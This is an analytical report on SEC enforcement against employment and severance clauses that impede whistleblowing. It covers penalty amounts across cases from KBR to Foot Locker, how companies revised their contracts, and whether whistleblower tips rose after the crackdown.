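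The SEC has a better answer in another part of the statute, which lets it make rules "necessary or appropriate" to implement the whistleblower provisions. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court accepted that Congress can give an agency discretion, and cited "appropriate" as a word that does so. A ban on gag clauses is easy to defend as a way to implement a programme that depends on people coming forward.

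Recent appeals court decisions do not settle the matter. *DC Circ. Decision Reaffirms SEC Authority Post-Loper Bright* (Sommers, Feith and Archer, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld a different SEC rule, which capped the fees that stock exchanges charge. The Second Circuit, which hears appeals from Marrero's court, has since applied *Loper Bright* to an SEC case. The title of *How 2nd Circ. Gave Loper Bright Real Force In SEC Cases* (Renshaw, Hacker and Keating, 2026) suggests that the agency cannot count on winning easily there.

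*Loper Bright* matters less for unenforced clauses, which depend mainly on the wording of the SEC's own rule. Gorenstein had already refused to defer to the SEC's position in the lawsuit and applied the rule's text directly. A judge who did the same with an award waiver would have to decide whether losing a payment impedes a communication, and could reasonably decide either way.

### Why a void clause still deters

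A gag clause can keep people from talking to the SEC even if a court would refuse to enforce it. The two investors who signed the 2017 agreement with Collector's Coffee cited it when they refused to answer SEC staff's questions voluntarily. They cooperated only after the SEC subpoenaed them. Marrero later held that the clause was illegal and unenforceable.

These investors had a lawyer, who told the SEC that the agreement prevented them from speaking voluntarily. Most employees who sign a separation agreement have less help. They would need to know that the rule exists and that it overrides what they signed, and a typical gag clause includes neither fact. The two investors and the Anheuser-Busch InBev witness show that some people act on the belief that these agreements bind them, though these examples are too few to show how common that belief is.

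Someone who correctly believes that a clause is void may still not want to prove it. The investors' agreement allowed them to respond to subpoenas, and they did only that. The company sued them anyway for breach of contract, fraud and conspiracy. The suit failed because the company never properly served them, but a former employee deciding whether to report cannot count on that happening again.

An example with invented figures shows how much of the deterrent comes from the lawsuit itself. Suppose that a former employee could lose $50,000 in severance pay by reporting. They see a 20% chance that the company will sue and a 10% chance that a court would then uphold the clause. Defending the case would cost them $40,000, which they would have to pay even if they won, as is usual in US courts. The expected cost of reporting is:

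20% × ($40,000 + 10% × $50,000) = $9,000

Now suppose that a lawyer convinces them that the clause is certainly void. The expected cost falls only to:

20% × $40,000 = $8,000

The clause keeps almost all of its deterrent effect, because that effect depends on the chance of being sued and hardly at all on the chance of losing. Rule 21F-17(a) can make a lawsuit less likely, since a company that sues violates the rule again. But this reassures only employees who have heard of the rule. Others may see the clause and stay silent without consulting a lawyer.

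## What did companies pay, and what else did they have to do?

Most companies that settled with the SEC over a gag clause alone paid a few hundred thousand dollars. In the twenty cases below, the median penalty is $326,000. Two financial firms, D. E. Shaw and J.P. Morgan Securities, paid $28 million between them, more than four-fifths of the total penalties. Most companies also corrected their contracts, and many had to write to the people who had signed the old ones.

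### Cases about clauses alone

The last column of the table divides each penalty by the number of people who signed. Several of the counts are minimums, so the penalty per person in those rows is a maximum. For the seven public companies that settled on 9 September 2024, the counts are of agreements rather than people, and Securities Lawyer 101, a legal website, took them from the SEC's orders.

| Year | Company | Clause type | Penalty | Signers, where known | Penalty per signer |
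|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | KBR | Approval requirement | $130,000 | – | – |
| 2016 | BlueLinx | Notice requirement, award waiver | $265,000 | About 178 | About $1,490 |
| 2016 | Health Net | Award waiver | $340,000 | About 600 by June 2013, more later | At most $567 |
| 2016 | NeuStar | Non-disparagement clause | $180,000 | At least 246 | At most $732 |
| 2017 | BlackRock | Award waiver | $340,000 | 1,067 | $319 |
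| 2021 | Guggenheim Securities | Approval requirement | $208,912 | More than 600 | Under $350 |
| 2022 | Brink's | Approval requirement | $400,000 | Thousands a year | Under $100 |
| 2023 | Monolith | Award waiver | $225,000 | – | – |
| 2023 | CBRE | No-complaint statement | $375,000 | 884 in the last two years | At most $424 |
| 2023 | D. E. Shaw | NDA with no exception, no-complaint statement | $10 million | – | – |
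| 2024 | J.P. Morgan Securities | Release for clients | $18 million | Hundreds | More than $18,000 |
| 2024 | Acadia Healthcare | Award waiver | $1,386,000 | 98 | $14,143 |
| 2024 | a.k.a. Brands | Award waiver | $399,750 | 40 | $9,994 |
| 2024 | AppFolio | Award waiver | $692,250 | – | – |
| 2024 | IDEX | Award waiver | $75,000 | 1 | $75,000 |
| 2024 | LSB Industries | Award waiver | $156,000 | 16 | $9,750 |
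| 2024 | Smart for Life | Award waiver | $19,500 | 2 | $9,750 |
| 2024 | TransUnion | Award waiver, notice requirement | $312,000 | 32 | $9,750 |
| 2024 | GQG Partners | NDA | $500,000 | – | – |
| 2026 | Foot Locker | Award waiver | $148,000 | About 148 | About $1,000 |

The J.P. Morgan figure is a rough minimum. The law firm Constantine Cannon says J.P. Morgan asked hundreds of clients to sign, and even 1,000 signers would work out to $18,000 each.

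None of this money goes to the people who signed the agreements. In the KBR case and in later ones, the SEC directed the penalty to the US Treasury. People also have little financial reason to report a gag clause, because only three of these twenty penalties exceeded the $1 million threshold for a whistleblower award. An employee who sends the agency only an unlawful contract will usually receive no award.

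Pillsbury, another law firm, thought Foot Locker's penalty might seem trivial for a company with $8 billion in revenue. The penalty equals about ten minutes of sales. A small penalty can still persuade a company to drop standard wording it gains little from, and Pillsbury saw no obvious benefit to Foot Locker from its waiver. But a penalty that small would hardly deter a company hiding a fraud, which could save far more by keeping a single employee quiet.

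The chance of paying anything also looks low. Securities Lawyer 101 searched company filings from the previous five years for one of the phrases that the SEC penalised in September 2024. It found the phrase in contracts filed by at least sixteen companies besides those penalised that month, although some may have changed the wording since.

### Cases where other charges drove the sum

Some larger settlements involved a gag clause but were mostly about other charges. Anheuser-Busch InBev paid about $6 million in 2016 to settle a case under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials. The SEC also charged the company over a secrecy clause that silenced a former employee.

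In December 2016, SandRidge Energy agreed to pay $1.4 million. Its separation agreements barred former employees from voluntarily contacting any government agency about a complaint or investigation. The SEC found that the company had also retaliated against an employee who questioned how it calculated its oil and gas reserves. *SEC enforcement actions under exchange act rule 21F-17* (White, 2017) reports that several employees and officers asked SandRidge to change the wording of the agreements. The company changed it for those who insisted but kept using the original wording for everyone else. Many of the agreements were in force while the SEC was investigating the company. Few of the other cases contain such clear evidence that a company knew its clause was a problem.

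Activision Blizzard, the video game company, paid $35 million in 2023. That case was mainly about disclosure controls, the procedures that bring important information to the executives who decide what the company must tell investors. The SEC found that Activision lacked adequate procedures for collecting complaints of workplace misconduct. A smaller part of the case concerned a gag clause that required former employees to notify the company if the SEC asked them for information. HomeStreet's $500,000 penalty likewise covered accounting violations as well as the company's search for a whistleblower.

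The SEC did not divide these sums between the charges, so they say little about the price of a gag clause.

### What seems to move the penalty

The SEC gives no formula for penalties in its orders, so any explanation of why one company paid more than another is inferred from the amounts.

The SEC seems to have set most of the September 2024 penalties at a fixed amount per agreement. LSB Industries, Smart for Life and TransUnion each paid exactly $9,750 per agreement. AppFolio paid 71 times $9,750, and a.k.a. Brands paid 41 times that amount, although the table lists forty agreements for it. It is unlikely to be a coincidence that five of the seven penalties are whole multiples of $9,750. The Acadia and IDEX penalties do not fit this pattern. IDEX, a large manufacturer, paid $75,000 over one agreement with one departing employee, so the SEC may have set a higher minimum for a company of its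 size.

If the SEC had a standard penalty per agreement, it took little account of how badly a clause obstructed reporting. TransUnion's total covers 29 agreements that waived whistleblower awards and three consulting agreements. The consulting agreements barred consultants from volunteering information to the government and required them to give the company ten days' notice before making a disclosure required by law. Those terms obstruct reporting much more directly than an award waiver does, yet the total works out as if the penalty were the same for all 32 agreements.

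The earlier penalties look more like round sums for a whole case. Health Net and BlackRock both paid $340,000, although 1,067 people signed BlackRock's waiver and the SEC counted about 600 signers for the first version of Health Net's. Texas Lawbook, a legal news site, pointed out in 2016 that KBR paid less than BlueLinx or Health Net for terms that were "arguably broader" than theirs. KBR's was the first case under the rule, and the SEC may have been lenient with a company that had no precedent to learn from. KBR attributed the amount to its good conduct and cooperation.

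The type of firm seems to affect the penalty, at least in the later cases. CBRE and D. E. Shaw both settled in September 2023, and both had required departing employees to state that they had filed no complaints. D. E. Shaw, which manages hedge funds, paid almost 27 times as much as CBRE. It had also used an NDA with no exception for the SEC, and it made deferred pay conditional on the no-complaint statement. Deferred pay at a hedge fund can be worth far more than ordinary severance. The SEC may also expect more of firms that it supervises directly.

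But other financial firms paid much less. They included BlackRock, one of the world's largest asset managers, and Guggenheim Securities, which had barred its staff from contacting regulators without approval from its legal or compliance department. Fenwick's *SEC Settles Seven Whistleblower Protection Actions* (2024) reports that GQG Partners, an investment adviser, settled over its NDAs on 26 September 2024 for $500,000. Timing could explain part of the difference, because D. E. Shaw and J.P. Morgan settled when the SEC was repeatedly breaking its own records for penalties.

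How long a company used its clause explains little about the size of its penalty. CBRE used its statement for about eleven years and paid $375,000, while J.P. Morgan used its release for about three years and paid $18 million. But more people sign a clause that stays in use longer, so duration would have raised the penalty indirectly wherever the SEC based it on the number of agreements.

Penalties have not been visibly higher when there was evidence that a clause silenced someone. The SEC found that NeuStar's clause had impeded at least one former employee, and NeuStar paid $180,000. Health Net and BlackRock each paid nearly twice as much, although the SEC knew of nobody their waivers had deterred. This is odd, because the rule exists to keep witnesses from being silenced. NeuStar may have paid less because it promptly and voluntarily removed the offending words once the SEC began to investigate.

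Early correction probably helps. BlueLinx was still using its clauses when it settled, and it paid more per signer than any other company before 2024 whose number of signers is known. BlackRock had dropped its waiver in a routine review before the SEC's staff contacted it, according to the legal blog SEC Actions. *SEC Notes Company's Helpful Voluntary Actions in Whistleblower Case* (2017), by the law firm Davis Polk, credits BlackRock's voluntary steps with helping to persuade the SEC to accept its offer. BlackRock's penalty was still no smaller than Health Net's, but BlackRock had many more signers.

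At the September 2024 rate of $9,750 per signer, Foot Locker would have paid $1.44 million for its 148 signers, but it paid about a tenth of that. It had begun to remove its waiver before the SEC contacted it, whereas the seven companies revised their templates only afterwards. It also settled under a new chair, who had criticised the agency's earlier pursuit of record penalties. Either difference could explain the lower penalty, and one case is not enough to separate their effects.

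### What else companies had to do

Every order discussed here whose full terms are known includes a cease-and-desist provision, which bars the company from breaking the rule again. If the company does so, the SEC can ask a court to penalise it for violating the order as well as the rule.

Companies also revised their contracts, usually before they settled. KBR added a sentence to its confidentiality statement telling witnesses that they could report to any government agency without asking the legal department or informing the company. The SEC went further with BlueLinx and wrote the new wording into the settlement. BlueLinx had to use it in every employee agreement that restricted confidential information, not only in its severance agreements. The new wording removed both obstacles the SEC had found by letting employees file a complaint with any agency and hand over documents "without notice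 to the Company", and by preserving their right to an award. Brink's also had to adopt replacement wording, which led to Peirce's objection.

People who signed an old agreement may still believe it applies after the company changes its template, so the SEC often required notices to former staff as well. KBR agreed to make reasonable efforts to contact everyone in the United States who had signed its statement since August 2011. It had to send them the SEC's order and tell them that they did not need permission to talk to the government. BlueLinx and Health Net had sixty days to make similar efforts to send former employees a link to the order and a statement that they could accept whistleblower awards. Anheuser-Busch InBev, NeuStar and BlackRock also agreed to send notices.

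These notices may be the most useful part of the settlements. They reach the people whom the clause was most likely to deter, and they come with an official document showing that the company had no right to impose it. They also cost little to send. However, the company only has to make reasonable efforts to reach people, and it may no longer have a current address for someone who left years ago. KBR, BlueLinx and Health Net had to certify in writing that they had done what they promised and supply evidence, but the evidence only had to show that they had sent the notices, not that anyone had read them.

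BlackRock made the broadest internal changes. It required all employees to take annual training that included a summary of their right to report to the SEC, and it updated its code of conduct and related policies. Unlike a corrected separation agreement, which employees receive as they leave, training reaches them while they can still see what is going on at the company.

All seven companies that settled in September 2024 revised their templates after the SEC contacted them, adding a statement that employees may give information to any authority and collect an award for it. The record is less clear on whether all seven also notified people who had already signed the earlier versions. Securities Lawyer 101 mentions such notices only in TransUnion's case, while Jenner & Block describes them as a feature of all seven settlements.

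Foot Locker's settlement was the lightest. The SEC imposed a penalty and a cease-and-desist order, but did not require the company to notify the 148 signers, use prescribed wording in future contracts or certify its compliance. The SEC considered steps that Foot Locker took promptly after the agency approached it, but did not list them, so the company may have contacted the signers voluntarily. If it did not, some of them probably still think they have given up any whistleblower award.

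### Fewer cases since January 2025

The SEC's enforcement has shrunk overall. It brought 583 actions of all kinds in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, 456 the next year and 348 the year after that, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Over those two years, the number of actions fell by 40% and civil penalties fell from $2.1 billion to $343 million.

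The middle figure makes the change look more gradual than it was. Fiscal 2025 began in October 2024, when Gary Gensler still chaired the SEC. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2024 Year-End Update* (2025) says the outgoing leadership filed a flurry of cases until its last days. Covington's *SEC Focused on Fraud as Actions Markedly Declined in 2025* (2025) reports that the SEC brought 35 of that year's 43 cases against broker-dealers before the presidential inauguration in January 2025 and eight in the roughly nine months after it.

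The latest total also includes more follow-on cases, which bar people from the securities industry after a conviction or court order elsewhere. In fiscal 2026, follow-on cases rose from 69 to 113, while standalone cases fell from 303 to 235 (SEC, 2026).

The SEC has almost stopped bringing cases under Rule 21F-17. The only known case since the change of administration is the Foot Locker settlement of May 2026. In September 2024 alone, the SEC settled at least eight such cases.

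The drop may not come entirely from a change of priorities. Pillsbury thinks many companies may have corrected their agreements after the earlier cases, leaving fewer violations to find. The agency also has fewer people to look for them. Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division* reports that the agency has lost hundreds of enforcement employees over two years.

The SEC's new leadership defends the decline as a correction. When it announced its fiscal 2025 results, the SEC (2026) accused its previous leadership of misusing resources "to pursue media headlines and run up numbers". Its main example was a series of 95 cases, with $2.3 billion in penalties, against firms that had failed to preserve business messages that employees sent on unapproved channels. It argued that these cases identified no direct harm to investors and produced no benefit for them. The agency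 believes fraud cases do more for investors, but they can take two years or more to develop, so a shift towards them would at first reduce the number of cases even if staff worked just as hard.

Atkins, who became chair in April 2025, has also objected to case counts as a measure of success. In a speech quoted in Mondaq's *SEC Enforcement Trends in the First Six Months*, he argued that rewarding staff only for bringing cases discourages them from deciding that a case should not go ahead. His point is sensible, and it applies with some force to gag clauses, because the violation is in the text of a document and an agency that wanted higher numbers could find plenty of easy cases.

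Critics reply that an agency has to enforce preventive rules before anyone is hurt. Gerald Hodgkins, a lawyer at Covington, argues in *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale* that the SEC has promoted compliance with such rules for decades and that its present approach departs from that history. A preventive rule loses much of its purpose if the agency waits for an injured investor, and with gag clauses the wait could be long because an effective clause also hides the injury.

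The two sides may be closer on gag clauses than on record-keeping. The SEC's list of misdirected cases covered unsaved messages, the registration of cryptocurrency firms and the legal definition of a securities dealer, but not whistleblower protection. An agency that wants to concentrate on fraud needs insiders to report it, so it has reason to keep contracts from discouraging them. WilmerHale notes that the SEC still brings other cases that don't involve fraud, such as those about safekeeping clients' assets. The SEC also brought the Foot Locker case, in which Pillsbury found no apparent fraud, investor harm or knowing violation.

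## How did companies change their contracts?

Companies that the SEC penalised usually kept their confidentiality terms and added an exception for reports to the government. They often based the exception on the wording that KBR adopted in 2015, but many used only part of that wording, or changed some documents and missed others. People were still signing waivers of whistleblower awards in 2024.

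### The contracts before KBR

By 2013, companies were largely avoiding outright bans on contacting the SEC, according to Katz, Marshall & Banks, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. In a letter to the SEC's commissioners, the firm said companies sought the same result "in a more roundabout and crafty manner". Moberly and colleagues quoted the letter in their 2014 article on internal-reporting requirements, award waivers and general secrecy clauses. The later cases against NeuStar and SandRidge showed that some companies still used outright bans.

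Some companies' contracts required employees to report problems internally first. The SEC had rejected that requirement as a condition for awards when it wrote its whistleblower rules, partly because it would deter some people. Employers did have a reasonable argument for hearing about a problem first. A company that learns of a violation early can correct it and report itself to the SEC, which often leads to a lighter penalty. The SEC's rules also let an employee who reports internally qualify for an award if the company then passes the information on.

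Lawyers' accounts cannot show how common such terms were, and outsiders rarely see the contracts, which are often confidential. But the Department of Labor has to approve settlements of employees' retaliation complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so it keeps copies. Moberly began requesting these copies in 2006 and spent eight years negotiating for them, which yielded 290 usable agreements dating from the Act's early years to 2013.

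| Term | Share of the 290 agreements |
|---|---|
| Employee must keep the settlement and the underlying facts confidential | 81.7% |
| Non-disparagement clause | 64.1% |
| Employee may disclose only what the law or a subpoena requires | 60.0% |
| Employee waives any future award or recovery | 43.8% |
| Employee must say whether they have already filed a claim or informed the government | 42.4% |
| Employee must tell the employer about a subpoena | 32.8% |
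| Employee may not voluntarily take part in a government investigation | 22.4% |
| Employee must tell the employer about later disclosures to the government | 2.1% |
| Carve-out for taking part in a government investigation | 41.7% |
| Carve-out for reporting misconduct to the government | 22.4% |

The notice requirement that most worried lawyers in 2014 was rare in these settlements, and only one of the 93 agreements dated 2010 to 2013 contained it. Waivers of awards or other recoveries were much more common, appearing in 43.8% of agreements from before 2010 and 55.9% of those from 2010 to 2013. Moberly suggested that some employers might have been responding to the new Dodd-Frank awards, but the increase was not statistically significant.

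These figures do not carry over easily to ordinary separation agreements, because everyone in the sample had already complained of retaliation and the employers knew that a government department would review the terms. Employers may well have been less careful with contracts that no official would read. Moberly also did not record whether the non-disparagement clauses covered statements to the government.

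The study gives some evidence of what persuades employers to add a carve-out. In a new manual issued in 2011, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the part of the Department of Labor that investigates these complaints, told its investigators to ask the parties to remove gag clauses or replace them with a set sentence protecting the employee's right to give information to the government. Among agreements that barred voluntary participation in investigations, the share with a carve-out like OSHA's rose from 33.3% before 2011 to 81.8% in 2011–2013. The later group had only 22 agreements, but the increase is too large to be explained by chance. All 22 still contained the restriction, so most of these employers had added a permission that contradicted it.

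### The KBR carve-out, part by part

In 2015, KBR made the same kind of change by adding two sentences to its confidentiality statement for witnesses. The SEC reproduced both sentences in its order.

The opening words, "Nothing in this Confidentiality Statement prohibits me from reporting", override the rest of the document. The clause is much wider than Rule 21F-17(a), since it covers possible violations of federal law or regulation and reports to "any governmental agency or entity". KBR named the Department of Justice, the SEC, Congress and the inspectors general (federal agencies' internal watchdogs) only as examples, so a witness doesn't have to work out which agency is the right one.

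KBR also permitted any other disclosure that federal whistleblower law protects. This part is less useful to someone without a lawyer, because they would have to know what the law protects. OSHA similarly warned in August 2016 guidance that adding "except as provided by law" to a broad clause may not be enough, because employees may not know their rights.

Under the remaining sentence, witnesses do not need "the prior authorization of the Law Department" to make a report, which reverses the old requirement. They are also "not required to notify the company" that they have made one. Without this second promise, a company could give up its right to approve reports and still demand to be told about them.

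The carve-out applied to only one form, so it did not change anything else KBR employees had signed. It did not mention violations of state law or dangerous conduct that breaks no law. It also did not mention whistleblower awards, because KBR's statement had not taken them away.

### How the wording spread

When it announced the KBR case, the SEC quoted McKessy urging other employers to "review and amend existing and historical agreements" that stop employees from reporting. Law firms passed the message on to clients. JD Supra's *The SEC Enforces Whistleblower Protection*, a client note on the case, advised companies to add a carve-out to their agreements and offered KBR's new wording as an example.

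Anheuser-Busch InBev changed its standard separation agreement the same year. The new version had departing employees acknowledge that they could report possible violations to a government agency and were "not required to inform the Company". Moberly notes that the SEC did not object to this wording when it settled with the brewer in 2016. NeuStar's revised agreement also allowed contact with federal agencies without notice or approval.

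The SEC soon asked for broader wording than KBR's. In June 2016 it settled with the brokerage Merrill Lynch over several violations, including restrictive severance agreements. Merrill Lynch had already told some departing employees that they could contact the SEC themselves, but only about the severance agreement and "its underlying facts and circumstances". The new wording allowed employees to contact the SEC, answer its questions, volunteer information or testify about any suspected violation. Two months later, the BlueLinx settlement added the right to hand over documents and keep a whistleblower award.

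By late 2016, copying KBR's sentences was therefore no longer enough. A company that added them to a severance agreement with an award waiver would have told employees they could report without its permission, but the agreement would still have required them to give up any whistleblower award.

The alert that the SEC's examination office published on 24 October 2016 brought these requirements together. WilmerHale's *SEC Examiners Focus on Investment Adviser and Broker-Dealer Compliance With Whistleblower Rules* (2016) calls it the agency's most comprehensive guidance to date on what it expected. Examiners were reading compliance manuals, codes of ethics, and employment and severance agreements. They looked for waivers of whistleblower awards and limits on the types of information an employee could give the authorities. They also looked for terms that might contribute to a violation, such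 as a statement that the employee had not assisted in any investigation of the firm, or permission to disclose only what the law required.

According to Andrews, Manley and Turoff, the alert also described corrective steps, including telling current employees about their right to contact the SEC and writing to former employees who had signed severance agreements. Examiners were citing firms for deficiencies and referring some to the enforcement division, so advisers and broker-dealers had good reason to check their documents before their next examination.

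The alert put less pressure on companies that the SEC does not routinely examine. The agency examines investment advisers and broker-dealers, but it does not send examiners to read the severance agreements of a shoe retailer or a hospital chain. Those companies could learn from the alert, but they would not expect anyone to check their contracts. The alert did not always work even among firms the SEC examines. Guggenheim Securities, for example, was still teaching staff its ban on contacting regulators in 2019.

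### Partial fixes

Many companies allowed whistleblower reports but kept a clause waiving any award for them. Health Net had done this in 2013, before the SEC had brought any cases over gag clauses, and Foot Locker was doing it a decade later. Acadia Healthcare used waivers in several types of contract, including employment and separation agreements. Securities Lawyer 101's *SEC Charges Seven Public Companies with Violations of Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024) places Acadia's 98 agreements between July 2019 and July 2023.

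Some carve-outs let employees report to the government but attached conditions. BakerHostetler, a law firm, warns against confidentiality clauses that make employees notify the company or its lawyers when they report. It also warns against clauses that require the company's lawyer to attend any interview with the SEC. An employee could hardly speak freely in such an interview, and the company would learn everything the SEC asked.

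The SEC has also pursued contradictions between a company's agreements and its policies, and within a single agreement, according to Regulatory and Compliance's *Words Matter* (2023). One company penalised in 2023 had an exception for court orders in its confidentiality terms, but the SEC considered the exception too narrow. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Employment Agreements in the SEC's Cross-Hairs* (2023) adds that the company's severance agreements reminded departing employees of the restrictions in their employment agreements. If a company corrects the employment agreement it gives to new staff, a reminder like this still refers older staff to the uncorrected version they signed.

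Foot Locker took from March to June 2024 to remove the award waiver from its separation agreements, which shows how a company can miss some of its own templates. According to the SEC, the company had several forms of the agreement for different layoffs, individual dismissals and resignations, and all of them contained the waiver. Whether a departing employee gave up an award that spring therefore depended on which form the company used.

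The three-month delay was short compared with the nearly four years covered by the order, and finishing in March would not have excused the earlier agreements. But the delay shows that a clause can stay in a company's agreements after the company decides to change it. After the settlement, Debevoise advised companies to check that old versions of their documents were no longer in use. A manager who reuses a saved copy of last year's agreement can bring back a clause that the legal department has deleted.

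A company that buys another can also inherit its old documents. Dick's Sporting Goods had already bought Foot Locker, in September 2025, when the SEC issued its order. Lopez's *Avoiding the Whistleblower Pitfall*, published by an insurance broker in November 2025, recommends reviewing contracts again as part of an acquisition. It also advises companies to list every template that restricts disclosure, use one standard carve-out in all of them and train the staff who issue the contracts. The advice also covers consulting and vendor agreements, which a review led by the personnel department could easily miss.

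### Why the same clauses were still there a decade later

Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of carve-outs in the agreements that companies file with the SEC. Securities Lawyer 101 searched for one problematic phrase, but the search did not show how many companies had corrected their contracts. The enforcement cases don't show this either, because they include only companies that got something wrong.

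A count of filed agreements would be useful but would probably make companies look better than they are. Public companies mainly file contracts with senior executives, which may be the first to get a careful review. Brink's, for example, updated its agreements for executives about two years before it updated those for new rank-and-file employees.

The survival of gag clauses could reflect low penalties, copied templates or a deliberate choice to keep them.

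Low penalties and a seemingly small risk of being caught gave companies little reason to hurry. In 2015 the law firm Cleary Gottlieb suspected that the SEC's staff would not devote "scarce resources" to searching routine employment agreements for overly broad terms, although the firm recognised that the SEC wanted the KBR case to send a message about them. If a company saw a 1% chance each year of a $300,000 penalty, its expected cost would be $3,000 a year, enough for only a few hours of a lawyer's time. A careful search through every template, manual and training course would cost far more.

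This explains why a company might not look for bad clauses, but it doesn't explain well why a company would keep one that somebody had already found, since adding a paragraph to a known template takes almost no work. Public companies also face some pressure from law firms acting for shareholders. According to Lopez, these firms search public filings for restrictive wording, demand that the company amend it and then ask for their fees. These demands can make it more expensive to neglect a clause, but only if the clause appears in a contract that outsiders can read.

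The award waivers look most like terms copied from older agreements. Before Dodd-Frank, employers used similar waivers to avoid paying twice for the same discrimination claim. An employee might settle with the company and then collect again if the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) won money for a group that included them. Courts had allowed employers to rule out that second payment. Corporate Compliance Insights' *SEC's Increasing Focus on Employer-Employee Confidentiality Agreements* explains that such waivers were familiar and lawful in that setting but had a different effect on the SEC's programme. HomeStreet's waiver even referred to the EEOC.

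Foot Locker's wording seems to have the same origin. Its employees waived relief even if an agency sought it on their behalf or they belonged to "a class". That fits a discrimination case, in which the EEOC can sue for a group of workers, but makes little sense for an SEC award, which whistleblowers have to claim for themselves. Most likely, someone took an old discrimination waiver and added the SEC to its list of agencies that employees could contact. The waiver of relief came after the list and applied to every agency on it, so an update meant to protect reporting would also have made clear that employees were giving up SEC awards.

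Copying from older templates cannot explain every case. Health Net and BlackRock added their waivers just after the SEC's rule took effect, and Health Net's cited the new award programme by section number, which no older template could have done. Both companies chose to remove the incentive to report, though they may have believed that a waiver was lawful as long as people remained free to report, since the SEC had not yet brought a case.

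SandRidge had even less excuse. The SEC's *Company Settles Charges in Whistleblower Retaliation Case* (2016) states that the company reviewed its separation agreements several times after the rule took effect in August 2011, yet kept using language that barred former employees from taking part in government investigations. Its in-house lawyers received several client alerts about the KBR case, according to Moberly. SandRidge was willing to change the wording for employees who insisted, so it could have corrected the agreement for everyone.

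The clearest signs that companies chose gag clauses deliberately come from contracts written or kept before 2017. Copying and neglect better explain the clauses at companies like Foot Locker, which started removing its waiver before the SEC contacted it. The evidence on motive is thin, however, because the SEC does not have to prove intent under Rule 21F-17(a) and its orders seldom explain why a company used a clause. Sullivan & Cromwell's *SEC Brings Additional Enforcement Actions Based on Employment Agreements* (2023, updated September 2024) lists waivers of whistleblower awards and no-complaint statements among the terms at issue in that month's seven settlements. By then the SEC had been penalising companies for award waivers for eight years, and any employment lawyer who followed its cases could have recognised one.

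## Did more people report once gag clauses were restricted?

The SEC received about 3,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2012 and about 27,000 in fiscal 2025, but the timing of the increase gives little reason to think its gag-clause cases caused it. Better evidence comes from states that narrowed what employers could hide with NDAs. After those laws took effect, workers wrote more negative reviews of their employers and complained more often to government agencies. The laws followed #MeToo and also protected workers from retaliation, so the change in contracts probably explains only part of the rise in complaints and negative reviews.

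### The SEC's tip counts

The SEC's whistleblower office publishes annual tip counts in its reports to Congress. Its fiscal year ends on 30 September, so the KBR order of April 2015 falls in fiscal 2015.

| Fiscal year | Whistleblower tips | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 3,001 | – |
| 2013 | 3,238 | +8% |
| 2014 | 3,620 | +12% |
| 2015 | 3,923 | +8% |
| 2016 | 4,218 | +8% |
| 2017 | 4,484 | +6% |
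| 2018 | 5,282 | +18% |
| 2019 | 5,212 | −1% |
| 2020 | 6,911 | +33% |
| 2021 | 12,210 | +77% |
| 2022 | 12,322 | +1% |
| 2023 | 18,354 | +49% |
| 2024 | 24,980 | +36% |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | +8% |

The SEC's first cases against gag clauses had no visible effect on the number of tips it received. Tips grew by about 10% a year from 2012 to 2014, before the SEC had brought any case under Rule 21F-17. They grew by about 7% a year over the next three years, when it penalised KBR, NeuStar, BlackRock and others. The biggest increase came in fiscal 2021, when such cases were still rare.

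The increases in tips in 2023 and 2024 look more promising as evidence that the SEC's cases encouraged reporting. The SEC brought five actions under the rule in fiscal 2023, according to its letter to Senator Charles Grassley (2024), and eleven more in fiscal 2024, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). Those two years account for half of the 32 actions it had ever brought for impeding reports, and tips doubled between 2022 and 2024.

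However, two people filed a large share of those tips. According to the same report, they sent nearly 7,000 in fiscal 2023 and more than 14,000 in fiscal 2024, when each averaged about 19 a day. The SEC attributes about 12,000 more to them in fiscal 2025. Over the three years, they filed almost half of all whistleblower tips.

| Fiscal year | All whistleblower tips | From the two people | From everyone else |
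|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | Nearly 7,000 | About 11,400 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | Over 14,000 | Under 11,000 |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | About 15,000 |

Tips from everyone else fell slightly in the year when the SEC brought a record number of gag-clause cases. People often call the whistleblower office's hotline to ask how to file a tip or whether the SEC will keep their name secret. The office returned more than 3,500 calls in fiscal 2023 and more than 3,000 the next year, so interest in reporting does not seem to have surged in 2024.

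Tips from everyone else rose by more than a third in fiscal 2025, which a defender of the cases could cite in their favor. The SEC brought most of its 2024 cases in September, the last month of the fiscal year, so any effect on tips would appear mainly in the 2025 count.

But other complaints to the agency grew almost as fast. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that the SEC received 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in fiscal 2025, nearly 19% more than the year before. Subtracting the whistleblower tips leaves roughly 20,000 other submissions in 2024 and 27,000 in 2025, an increase of about a third. Many of these presumably came from people who had never signed a gag clause, such as investors complaining about a broker, so a change in employment contracts would give them no new reason to write. Whatever led them to complain more may also have produced most of the extra whistleblower tips.

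The number of tips that whistleblowers labelled as concerning corporate disclosures and financial statements, which employees of public companies are well placed to report, rose by about half between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025. The category grew from about 8% of all tips to about 11%, or from roughly 2,000 tips to 3,000. We would expect such an increase if the September 2024 settlements had encouraged employees to come forward, but it is weak evidence that they did, because whistleblowers choose the category themselves and the two prolific filers may have chosen this one often.

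### Awards, publicity and easy filing

Large awards are a plausible reason for some of the growth, since news of a nine-figure award reaches far more people than an order about a severance agreement. The SEC awarded nearly $600 million in fiscal 2023, its highest annual total, including $279 million to one person. Financial Advisor's *SEC payouts to whistleblowers plummet despite record surge in tips* mentions the lure of such payouts when it describes a programme "straining under the weight of its success".

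Tips don't closely track awards from year to year. The SEC awarded only about $60 million in fiscal 2025, and tips rose anyway. People may respond to awards they read about years earlier, or may not know how much the agency has paid recently.

The SEC's online portal makes filing easy, especially for people who file repeatedly, which helps explain how two people could send more tips in one year than the whole country sent in fiscal 2021. But the rules already allowed online filing in 2011, so the portal alone cannot explain a jump ten years later.

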